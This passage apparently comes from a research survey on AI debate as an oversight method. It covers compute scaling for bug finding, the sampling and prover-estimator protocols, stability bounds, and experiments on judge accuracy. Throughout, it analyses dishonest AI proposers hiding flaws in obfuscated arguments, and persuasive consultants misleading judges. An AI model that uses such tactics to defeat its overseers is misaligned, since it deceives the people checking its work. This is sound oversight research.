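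They simulated extra machines by rescaling the times in their records, so that a bug found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so finding new bugs would take more computing power in practice.

Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find bugs that one machine already finds. With 512 machines, the average time to find the same vulnerabilities would fall from 5 hours and 40 minutes to less than a minute. This follows almost directly from the rescaling. But each doubling added only roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so finding new ones at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines. This pattern explained more than 97% of the variation in the vulnerability data. Measures of how much code the fuzzers reached mostly followed the same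 pattern, though for some programs each doubling added less and less.

Böhme and Falk explain this by summing the repeated-sampling formula over all bugs. A bug that one random input finds with probability p is likely to turn up once the number of inputs, n, is well above 1/p. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly over powers of two, so about as many bugs have a p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million. Each doubling of n should then find about the same number of new bugs.

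In one simulation, 1,000 bugs had chances of discovery spread in this way, from near certainty down to about 1 in 4 billion. That range covers 32 doublings, so doubling the number of machines finds about 31 more bugs. A thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, finds about 310 more.

The pattern depends on this spread. If there is only one bug, or if all bugs are equally easy to find, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of machines until it approaches certainty. A debate critic can't count on such growth, even though it often needs only one flaw. It doesn't know how hard the flaw is to find, and a dishonest proposer can run the same fuzzer first and defend only a program that passes.

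Suppose the proposer's search covers the easiest 10 of the 32 doublings in the simulation. A critic with twice the proposer's budget then finds roughly 1 in 22 of the remaining flaws, and a critic with a thousand times the budget finds a little less than half.

Böhme and Falk conclude that bug hunters need smarter fuzzers rather than just more machines. A practitioner they consulted noted that better ways of generating inputs can make a bug orders of magnitude easier to find. For example, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format avoids wasting most of its inputs on files that the program rejects immediately.

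### Whether language models escape the cost law

A language model can read the code and its documentation, guess where the assumptions might fail and write a test for that case. A bug that random inputs almost never trigger may then be fairly easy to find.

Early results were poor. In the REFUTE benchmark, from early 2025, a model is given a programming-contest problem with an incorrect solution and must find an input that breaks it. Human experts had found such inputs for these solutions. The best models of the time broke fewer than 9% of them, even when they could run code, although their contest ratings implied that they could solve up to 48% of the problems. Showing them a correct solution as well did not close the gap. Most models did worse overall when told to use random search, but they broke 6% of the solutions they had previously failed to break.

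*Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026) and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* still cite the 9% figure, but it describes models nearly two years old and is a poor guide to current ones.

Maaz and colleagues tested a full search for bugs on real software. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, looked for claimed properties of each package and wrote property-based tests for them. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the property was mistaken before reporting a bug.

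The researchers reviewed 50 of its reports and judged that 56% described valid bugs (95% confidence interval: 42% to 70%). They would have sent 32% to the software's maintainers. At $5.56 per report, they estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. By the same arithmetic, each bug worth sending to maintainers costs about $17. Both costs may be too low, because the sample excluded the 20% of reports that a model had scored lowest.

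*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for bugs that were much better hidden. The model ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain a vulnerability. Then, in separate runs starting from different files, it read the code and ran the program to test whether suspected vulnerabilities were real.

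| Search | Extent | Total cost | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues, 100 Python packages | 933 modules | $5,474 | 984 reports, 56% valid in the sample |
| Carlini and colleagues, the OpenBSD operating system | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | A 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings |
| Carlini and colleagues, the FFmpeg media library | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | A 16-year-old bug and several other important ones |

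The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A critic who needed that particular bug would have had to budget for the whole search, which cost up to 400 times as much. The search also produced other findings, so the average cost per finding was several hundred dollars at most. The runs started from different files, so one success in a thousand runs doesn't measure how often repeated attempts on the same file would succeed. A critic who already suspected the right file might have needed far fewer runs.

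The FFmpeg result is good evidence that a language model can find bugs that random search misses. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs, and fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the bug for 16 years. A better model also finds more crashes in the same number of runs. With one run on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source projects, two earlier Claude models each produced 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest kind and about 100 of the next mildest. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes of these two kinds combined.

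None of this shows that language models can keep finding new bugs without exponentially more compute. Once developers have fixed the bugs a model finds easily, the bugs it tends to miss remain. The total from a thousand runs doesn't show how quickly new findings became rarer.

Tools also reduce false alarms, but how much depends on the property being checked. Carlini and colleagues used a sanitizer that detects forbidden memory access, which is always an error. They sent the Firefox developers 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all of them were real. Maaz and colleagues had a much lower rate of valid reports because their agent had to infer from names and documentation what the code was meant to do.

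### The Jacobian conjecture

Mathematicians tried to settle the Jacobian conjecture from 1939 until July 2026, when a single counterexample refuted it. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of n complex numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near it. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first one everywhere.

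On July 19, Levent Alpöge announced a map of three variables that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post on his blog What's new, gives it explicitly. It sends (x, y, z) to the three values

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Anyone can check the three points using fractions. At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Checking the determinant takes more algebra, which a computer can do immediately.

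*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that other people had checked the result in Lean by the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) separately checks it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and proves that the map gives counterexamples in every dimension from three up.

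Checking a proof can be much harder. In 2004, a mathematician who had spent about a hundred hours on a claimed proof of the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture vouched for every detail. The proof later turned out to have a flaw (Wikipedia, *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*).

Finding the counterexample by brute force was almost hopeless. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each. Even if each could take just three values, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

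Tao's explanation shows how much a better description of the problem shrinks the search. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic and the multiplication can't be undone globally. With suitable scaling, it can be undone locally, because we can still tell which factor came from which polynomial after a small change to the cubic.

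The remaining task is to cut this construction down to three dimensions without losing these properties. Tao considers only three essentially different ways to do this, and one of them works. But this is easy to see only in hindsight, and nobody had known to look there.

It isn't clear how much work the original search took. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, writes that he couldn't tell how Alpöge had found the map, except that Alpöge had used AI. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, then showed how elementary mathematics could have led to a counterexample. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that the original search had taken more than a one-line prompt.

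Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that an infinite family of counterexamples appeared the day after the first became public, and that a geometric explanation followed on July 23. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how its author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model found one without further help, and Claude Fable 5 then found a smaller one.

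The honest side in an obfuscated argument also knows that a flaw exists. Knowing this can help a critic decide what to look for, but the model in this case also had a closely related result to build on.

Before July 2026, a judge could have taken decades of failed searches as evidence that the conjecture was true. An honest critic would have had no refutation to offer, even though a very short one existed. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, and the lack of a counterexample there doesn't prove it.

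### Claims that tools cannot settle

A counterexample refutes a formal property, but the debaters may still disagree about whether that property expresses the original claim. An agent built by Maaz and colleagues tested whether LookupDict, a class in the Python library requests, behaved like an ordinary dictionary, as its name and design suggested. It did not, but a maintainer had already explained that it was never meant to. The agent also reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers said this was intended, because of differences between calendars, but agreed that it was confusing. In both cases the test result was correct, and more testing would not have settled whether the behavior was a bug.

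Stricter tests can reject more correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports on automatically generated tests for programming problems. On one problem, the new tests cut the number of incorrect solutions that passed from 13 of 32 to 1, but only 18 of 73 correct solutions still passed. On two other problems, the tests required programs to handle inputs outside the intended specification. A critic could present a correct program's failure on such tests as a reproducible counterexample.

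Formal proofs have the same weakness. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The statement "n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n" is therefore false in Lean, because 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. A critic can prove this, but the proof doesn't refute a proposer who meant ordinary subtraction. Ramos and colleagues guarded against this kind of mismatch by proving that the formal derivatives in their determinant are the usual derivatives from analysis.

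Other claims have no agreed formal version. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* sums up the general limit as "refutation needs something refutable". For example, a tool can check whether the passport will arrive in time for a trip to Bali, but not whether Bali is the better vacation.

Even in software, deciding whether a reported bug is valid and how severe it is takes some judgement. Carlini and colleagues had experts review 198 vulnerability reports, and the experts exactly matched the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The two people who reviewed the property-based testing reports agreed with each other much less often on whether a bug was valid and worth reporting. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they had to discuss their differences to reach a verdict.

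## How many checks an argument needs, and when estimates can replace a located flaw

Many disputed claims have no counterexample that a program can run, so the debaters have to break them down into questions that a person can answer. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project and says that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The agent might cite 99 published papers in support, each of which depends on further claims about data and methods.

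The result is a tree with the disputed claim at the top. Each claim splits into q subclaims (the width of the tree), and after d rounds of splitting (its depth) the leaves are small enough for the judge to decide. With q = 99 and d = 3, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves.

A debate should visit only a few of the steps in an argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the complexity theory of debate, explains why. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 smaller ones, for a million in the complete version. In a debate, the critic picks one step, the proposer expands only that one, and the critic picks again from the smaller steps, so the proposer writes out about 2,000 steps.

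This works only if the critic can tell which step is wrong. If one false leaf can overturn the whole argument and neither debater has any idea where it is, the critic may have to check all q^d leaves.

The effect of one false subclaim depends on the rule for combining subclaims, which both sides accept at the start. Under one common rule, a claim holds only if all its subclaims hold, while a majority rule can allow a claim to hold even when several subclaims are false.

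### Stability and fractional block sensitivity

Suppose the disputed assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 papers are correct and support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. A majority is 50, so if the assumption is unjustified, the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a wrong one. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one error is enough to lose the majority, so the critic's chance can be as low as 1 in 50. If all 99 papers must be correct and support the assumption, it can be as low as 1 in 99.

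Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any rule. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. When every subclaim must hold, each one is a sensitive block by itself. For the 66 papers, any 17 form a sensitive block.

The measure is the number of sensitive blocks that fit into the argument without overlapping, with fractions of blocks allowed. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes it as a packing problem. The 66 papers have room for three separate blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over. With fractions, the number is 66/17, or about 3.88. As a linear program, with a weight w(B) for each sensitive block B, it is

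maximize Σ w(B), where every w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight t(i) on each subclaim:

minimize Σ t(i), where every t(i) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1.

For the 66 papers, the best solution gives each a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 papers a weight of zero. Any 17 of the 66 then have a total weight of 1, and all the weights again sum to 66/17. If all 99 papers have to hold, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 99.

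Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach the same quantity by studying how errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion. They call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. They prove that this holds exactly when the fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. An error of 1 percentage point per paper can shift the conclusion by up to 3.88 points under the majority rule with 66 papers, and by up to 99 points if every paper has to hold.

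This definition, from the July 2026 revision of their work, limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. An earlier version limited the error in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to the subclaims before it. That led to a mistake in the main theorem, which three of the authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected.

The two definitions differ in how they treat errors that occur together. Suppose each of the 66 papers has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, 17 of them will practically never occur at once. But a random group of 17 could also be wrong together in 3.88% of cases, and none wrong otherwise. Each paper is still wrong 1% of the time, but the majority now fails 3.88% of the time. The old definition did not cover such arrangements, so it made some arguments look much more stable than they are.

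### A critic that samples instead of searching

The protocol of Li and colleagues uses the dual weights to tell the critic where to look. Each round has three steps, and the judge comes in at the end:

1. The proposer splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. It loses at once if these answers don't imply the answer it gave for the current claim.
2. The critic computes the fractional block sensitivity of the split. If this is above an agreed limit ρ, the argument is too fragile and the proposer loses.
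3. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight t(i), and the debate moves on to that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, the judge answers the question at the leaf. The proposer wins if the judge agrees with its answer.

The critic needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaims are true. For a majority vote, the weights follow from symmetry. An arbitrary rule for 99 subclaims could have an astronomical number of sensitive blocks, and each adds a constraint to the linear program, so in practice the rule has to be simple.

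To prove this, suppose the proposer's answer to the current claim is false, and let B be the set of subclaims it has answered wrongly. The proposer's answers to the subclaims imply the false answer, while the correct answers imply the true one. So B is not empty, and correcting the answers in it changes the conclusion. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so the critic picks a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

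The proposer then has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, the debate is at a leaf that the proposer has answered wrongly with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d),

unless the proposer has already lost. At the leaf, the judge contradicts it.

For the tree with 970,299 leaves, suppose ρ is 4, a round figure just above 3.88. Each run then catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. After 293 independent runs, the chance of at least one catch is 1 − (63/64)^293, just over 99%. The judge answers at most 293 questions, while checking every leaf would take about 3,300 times as many.

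The number of runs depends heavily on how narrow the proposer's margin is. The following figures use the exact sensitivity and assume that every claim in the tree has the same margin:

| Rule and claimed support, out of 99 subclaims | ρ | Minimum chance of a catch per run, at depth 3 | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 claimed true | 1.98 | 1 in 8 | 34 |
| Majority, 66 claimed true | 3.88 | 1 in 59 | 268 |
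| Majority, 55 claimed true | 9.17 | 1 in 770 | 3,545 |
| Majority, 50 claimed true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

In the last row, checking every leaf once would be cheaper than sampling, because random runs visit some leaves repeatedly.

A developer with more compute can set a higher limit on ρ and so accept more fragile arguments. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sensitivity and inference compute. At a depth of 3, raising the limit from 4 to 8 increases the number of runs from 293 to 2,356. Each doubling of the limit at this depth requires about eight times as many runs, and at a depth of 10 it would require about a thousand times as many.

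An honest proposer wins every run, whatever the critic does, if it can find a robust enough way to split each claim and answer all the subclaims. In the example, it has to answer 99 subclaims in each of three rounds, so 293 runs require up to 87,021 answers, or fewer if it reuses answers from earlier runs. Honesty is each side's best strategy regardless of what the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual claim.

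These results treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. If the judge makes random mistakes on 1% of leaves, an honest proposer has about a 95% chance of at least one wrongful loss in 293 runs. Asking the judge again about each leaf where it contradicts the proposer would remove most random mistakes, but would not correct a misconception that the judge holds every time.

### Why no protocol can do much better

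Li and colleagues prove that no critic can manage with far fewer questions than random sampling needs if it can learn about the judge's views only by asking. In their model, an honest critic and the judge work together as a single checker, which sees the entire tree, chooses each question in light of earlier answers, and can talk to the proposer without limit. Even so, if the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε has to ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions.

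For a sensitivity of exactly 4 at each of three levels and 99% reliability, any protocol in this model needs at least 63 questions. The sampling protocol needs up to 293, so another protocol could reduce the number by at most a factor of about five.

The proof uses the optimal packing to draw a sensitive block at random so that each leaf appears in it with probability at most ρ^(−d). However the checker spreads its m questions over the leaves, even at random, a block drawn this way contains on average at most a fraction ρ^(−d) of those questions, so at least one block contains no more than that. Two judges who disagree only about the leaves in this block reach opposite conclusions about the whole argument, but the checker can't tell them apart until it asks about one of those leaves, which happens with probability at most m × ρ^(−d).

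Sensitivities multiply from one level to the next in a pattern already known from the theory of Boolean functions. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan studied it in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013). Kulkarni and Tal note in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2016) that the measure equals, up to a constant factor, the number of bits a randomized checker must read to verify a claimed input. Much of the lower bound therefore comes from older results, which Li and colleagues adapted to debate.

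The bound also assumes that each leaf is a different question. If all 99 leaves under an "all must hold" claim are the same question, the rule's sensitivity is still 99, but one answer decides the claim. Real arguments fall between these extremes, since papers share data sets and functions share libraries. A critic who notices the overlap can ask fewer questions.

### Whether private computation can replace questions to the judge

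The lower bound is on how many of the judge's answers the critic needs, however long it spends analyzing the tree. But a language model can already predict a lot of what people would say. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat a debater's question to the judge as a prediction of the human answer, and count only the questions a person actually answers as human time.

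A critic that predicts the judge well can therefore replace human time with inference compute. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate, which bounds the honest side's work by having the full argument written out, would need only one answer from the judge. But the debaters would still do work proportional to q^d.

The critic may be able to ask the judge fewer questions by running the 293 descents privately against a copy of the proposer, predicting the judge's answer at each leaf, and bringing only a failing branch to the real judge. The proposer would have to commit to its answers in advance so that it couldn't change them in the real debate. A mistaken objection would use up one question to the judge, but nobody would notice if the critic wrongly predicted that the judge would accept a false leaf.

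Prediction changes who does the work without reducing the total. The lower bound treats the critic and the judge as one checker, so the critic's predictions also count toward the ρ^d answers. A critic can get below that number only if it knows something about how the answers relate to each other.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single AI system that proves its answer to a checker without any opponent. If the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, so that the value at one point constrains the values at others, the checker needs only one query, at least against a prover with limited computing power. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods would carry over to human judgments, because someone would essentially have to "read the code" that produces those judgments.

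Without such structure, Chen and colleagues' protocols also depend on the result holding despite errors in any small share of the answers, which lets the checker check only a sample. Li and colleagues calculate that an argument that holds despite errors in any 5% of its answers has a ρ of at most about 20. For fragile computations, Chen and colleagues cite an impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the output depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the checker has to verify them all.

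The lower bound therefore applies to critics with no special insight. An expert critic, such as an experienced physicist, might still find the flaw in a fragile argument after a few questions, but a protocol can't guarantee this for every argument a dishonest proposer might construct.

### Estimates in place of a located flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic doesn't choose where to look at all. It gives probabilities, and the proposer tries to show that they are wrong:

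1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the proposer earns a small first reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The proposer splits the current claim into q subclaims. The critic gives probabilities for their answers, including how the answers depend on each other.
3. The proposer bets on whether the critic's earlier estimate for the current claim was too high or too low. It gains if the new probabilities imply a value in the predicted direction and loses if they imply the opposite.
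4. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and the critic's estimate for it.
5. At the leaf, the judge gives the answer, and the proposer wins or loses a final bet on the critic's last estimate.

The game is zero-sum, so the critic loses whatever the proposer gains. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, from 1/ρ^(d+1) for the first reward to 1 for the final bet.

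Suppose the proposer makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The critic can say so and give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The proposer then picks one subclaim and splits it into ten more in the same way, so the critic gives each of those a 1% chance of being false. After another such split, the figure is 0.1%.

The proposer can now bet that the last estimate, a 99.9% chance of being true, is too low. It gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so it breaks even on average. The honest critic has defended itself without knowing where the flaw is.

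In ordinary debate, a dishonest critic could express the same vague suspicion about a correct argument, but here the proposer can get the critic penalized for it. Each of the critic's estimates has to be consistent with the one before, so a lie about the main claim requires errors further down. In a ρ-stable argument, an error at one level requires an error at least 1/ρ times as large in some subclaim at the next level. The proposer picks that subclaim, and the stakes there are ρ times as high, so postponing the lie never reduces the penalty. The judge exposes whatever error is left at the leaf.

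### What the two guarantees cover

Under the first guarantee, an honest proposer that can split the question in a ρ-stable way and answer every subclaim correctly has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), regardless of how much compute the critic has. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, or about 0.0039. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for a small share of questions on which these conditions fail.

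The second guarantee protects an honest critic. For every strategy that a proposer might use, some critic with a limited amount of extra compute keeps the proposer's average reward below

P(the proposer's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin of error that can be made smaller at a higher cost. This holds even if the argument is obfuscated or fragile. A proposer that is right 60% of the time would earn at most about 0.0023 plus η in the example, compared with at least 0.0039 for one that is always right. The margin has to be small compared with 0.0039, or the guarantee has no force.

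The second guarantee is weaker than its counterpart in the sampling protocol. It holds on average over many questions, so the critic may still lose on some of them. It also guarantees only that each proposer strategy has a critic suited to it, and that critic may not do well against a different strategy.

The two debaters also need similar knowledge. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a commenter asked what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both sides the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model. If the proposer is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the critic can't defend against. The guarantee for an honest proposer holds against critics of any size, but an honest critic has no matching guarantee against a proposer that knows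 much more.

### The critic's overhead

The critic in the second guarantee needs a circuit, or fixed sequence of operations, of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question and each operation may consult the proposer's strategy. The notation O(…) hides a constant factor. How hard it is to find the flaw doesn't enter the formula at all. In the RSA-2048 debate, for example, the critic would not have to factor the number.

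The width of the tree matters most, because the critic has to represent probabilities for all 2^q combinations of answers:

| Subclaims per split (q) | q · 2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 5 | 163,840 |
| 10 | about 10.7 billion |

Each extra subclaim multiplies this factor by a little more than 8. At q = 99 the factor would have 92 digits, so the bound is useless for the tree of papers, which the sampling protocol handles easily. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant that doesn't grow with the question.

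The other factors also make the bound large. For example, in a tree with q = 5 and d = 3, suppose the proposer always claims that four of five subclaims are true and a majority decides. Two errors are needed to change the result, so ρ is 4/2 = 2 and the honest reward is at least 1/16. With η at a tenth of that, the formula gives about 38 billion times n, although the tree has only 125 leaves. This is an upper limit, and a real critic may need much less, but the bound improves on checking everything only in very large trees. Since η has to shrink along with 1/ρ^(d+1), the bound grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d), so it can fall below q^d only if ρ² is smaller than q.

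### A good critic exists, but training has to find it

The proof constructs the critic in stages, starting with arbitrary estimates. Each stage checks whether the proposer's strategy could be used to distinguish the estimates from the true answers and, if so, adjusts the estimates to remove that difference. A standard result on this kind of step-by-step optimization shows that the process ends after a limited number of adjustments, so the final critic is fairly small.

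Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which take exponential compute to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say so, and prove that a good critic of moderate size exists. Whether ordinary training finds such a critic is an empirical question. Additional inference compute does not help a critic whose estimates are systematically bad.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a critic to estimate whether subclaims are correct. They used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as proposer and critic, and larger models as the judge, on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They trained the critic directly on the judge's verdicts about subclaims, which should be easier than learning from wins and losses, but its estimates didn't improve reliably. The 1-billion-parameter critic's accuracy stayed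 around 60%, and in a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the critic's estimates were close to 50% at every level. The proposer barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their experiment can't rule out that the models, which are far below the current state of the art, were too weak. Training the largest one for 120 iterations took four days. Guan and Hou also kept the trees shallow and didn't test deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a capable critic could learn to handle obfuscated arguments.

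### True arguments that the protocols reject

Both protocols avoid obfuscation, but they also penalize some true arguments. Suppose a true claim depends on ten subclaims that must all hold, each of these depends on ten more, and so on for three levels, while the rewards are set for ρ = 4. A dishonest critic can say that exactly one of the 1,000 leaves is false. This denies the proposer the first reward of 0.0039, while the critic loses only 0.001 at the leaf. The critic gains by lying, so the honest proposer does worse than one that wrongly agrees with the critic. In the sampling protocol, the proposer would lose in the first round because the split's sensitivity of 10 exceeds the limit of 4.

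Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They also argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. For much the same reason, researchers who combine many studies often check whether dropping any one study changes the outcome.

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In her comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, where the difficulty was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated was always a safe option. She noted that the stability requirement rules out any proof that needs every step to be correct. Her comments concern the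 original definition of stability, but the corrected one has the same effect on long proofs.

The proposer needs only one robust argument, even if all the others it could make are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if every judgment in an argument has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence, the proposer can make the argument robust by taking a majority vote over those pieces. But the judge's answers alone can't establish that the evidence is independent, and the vote doesn't help if the same misconception would mislead the judge about every piece. Nobody knows how often real questions have enough independent evidence. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better if they had used more of it.

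Mathematical subclaims often depend on long chains of steps that must all hold. If the proposer can supply a Lean proof, the proof checker can settle the whole chain as a single leaf, and the debaters can concentrate on the parts that need human judgment.

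## Whether a larger budget changes the judge's verdict

Finding a flaw helps the honest side only if the judge then rules in its favor. Several teams have given debaters more inference compute, without retraining them, and measured the effect on verdicts. Most raised both sides' budgets together. An equal increase tests whether debate favors the truth when both sides have more compute, whereas a one-sided increase tests how much extra compute helps the side that gets it.

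### More samples for both sides

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates on QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Two debaters read the story and argued for three rounds, one for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and a program marked which quotations came from the story.

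The team strengthened a debater by sampling up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Like the judge, that model had no access to the story, so it could not check whether an argument was true. More samples can still bring in better evidence, because the judge was told to trust only verified quotations, and debaters with more samples used more of these quotations.

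When both sides drew 16 samples per argument, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, picked the correct answer in 76% of debates, and human judges in 88%. Without any arguments to read, GPT-4-Turbo was right 48% of the time and humans 60%. Across debaters of many different strengths, verdicts were more accurate when both sides were stronger. Stronger debaters were better at defending either answer, but they improved more when defending correct ones.

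In consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, more samples instead made the judge less accurate, and persuasiveness increased most for consultants with wrong answers. This may be partly because the judge was gullible. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael said that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He added that the result for debate held up in a later paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used a better-calibrated judge and debaters trained to win.

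Longer debates did not make judges more accurate when Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after two rounds. Debate also did not help when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In earlier tests on general-knowledge questions, Claude 2 did no better when judging GPT-4 debaters than when answering alone. The gains on QuALITY therefore probably come mostly from debaters revealing evidence that the judge lacks.

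### From a strength gap to a win rate

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one debater's rating is d points above the other's, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Each debater has one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing wrong ones. When two copies of a debater meet, the gap between these ratings determines how often the honest copy wins, which is the judge's accuracy. An advantage of 100 points for the honest copy corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%.

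The team's tournament also matched copies of one model with different numbers of samples. Each copy argued for the correct answer in half the debates. The published win rates average over the two halves, but they still show how much it matters which side has the larger budget.

Let a be the judge's accuracy when the honest side has the larger budget, and b its accuracy when the dishonest side has it. The debater with the larger budget wins a share a of the first group of debates and 1 − b of the second, so its average win rate is

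w = (a + 1 − b)/2, which means that a − b = 2w − 1.

GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 samples beat the same model with one sample in 77.4% of debates. The judge was therefore 54.8 percentage points more accurate when the honest side had the 16 samples than when the dishonest side did. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the judge was right at most 45.2% of the time when the dishonest side had the larger budget, which is worse than a coin toss.

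| Model and samples per argument | Win rate with more samples | Elo gap | Difference in judge accuracy (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 214 | 54.8 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 4 against 1 | 62.1% | 86 | 24.2 points |
| Claude 2.1, 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 70 | 19.8 points |
| Claude 2.1, 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 39 | 11.2 points |
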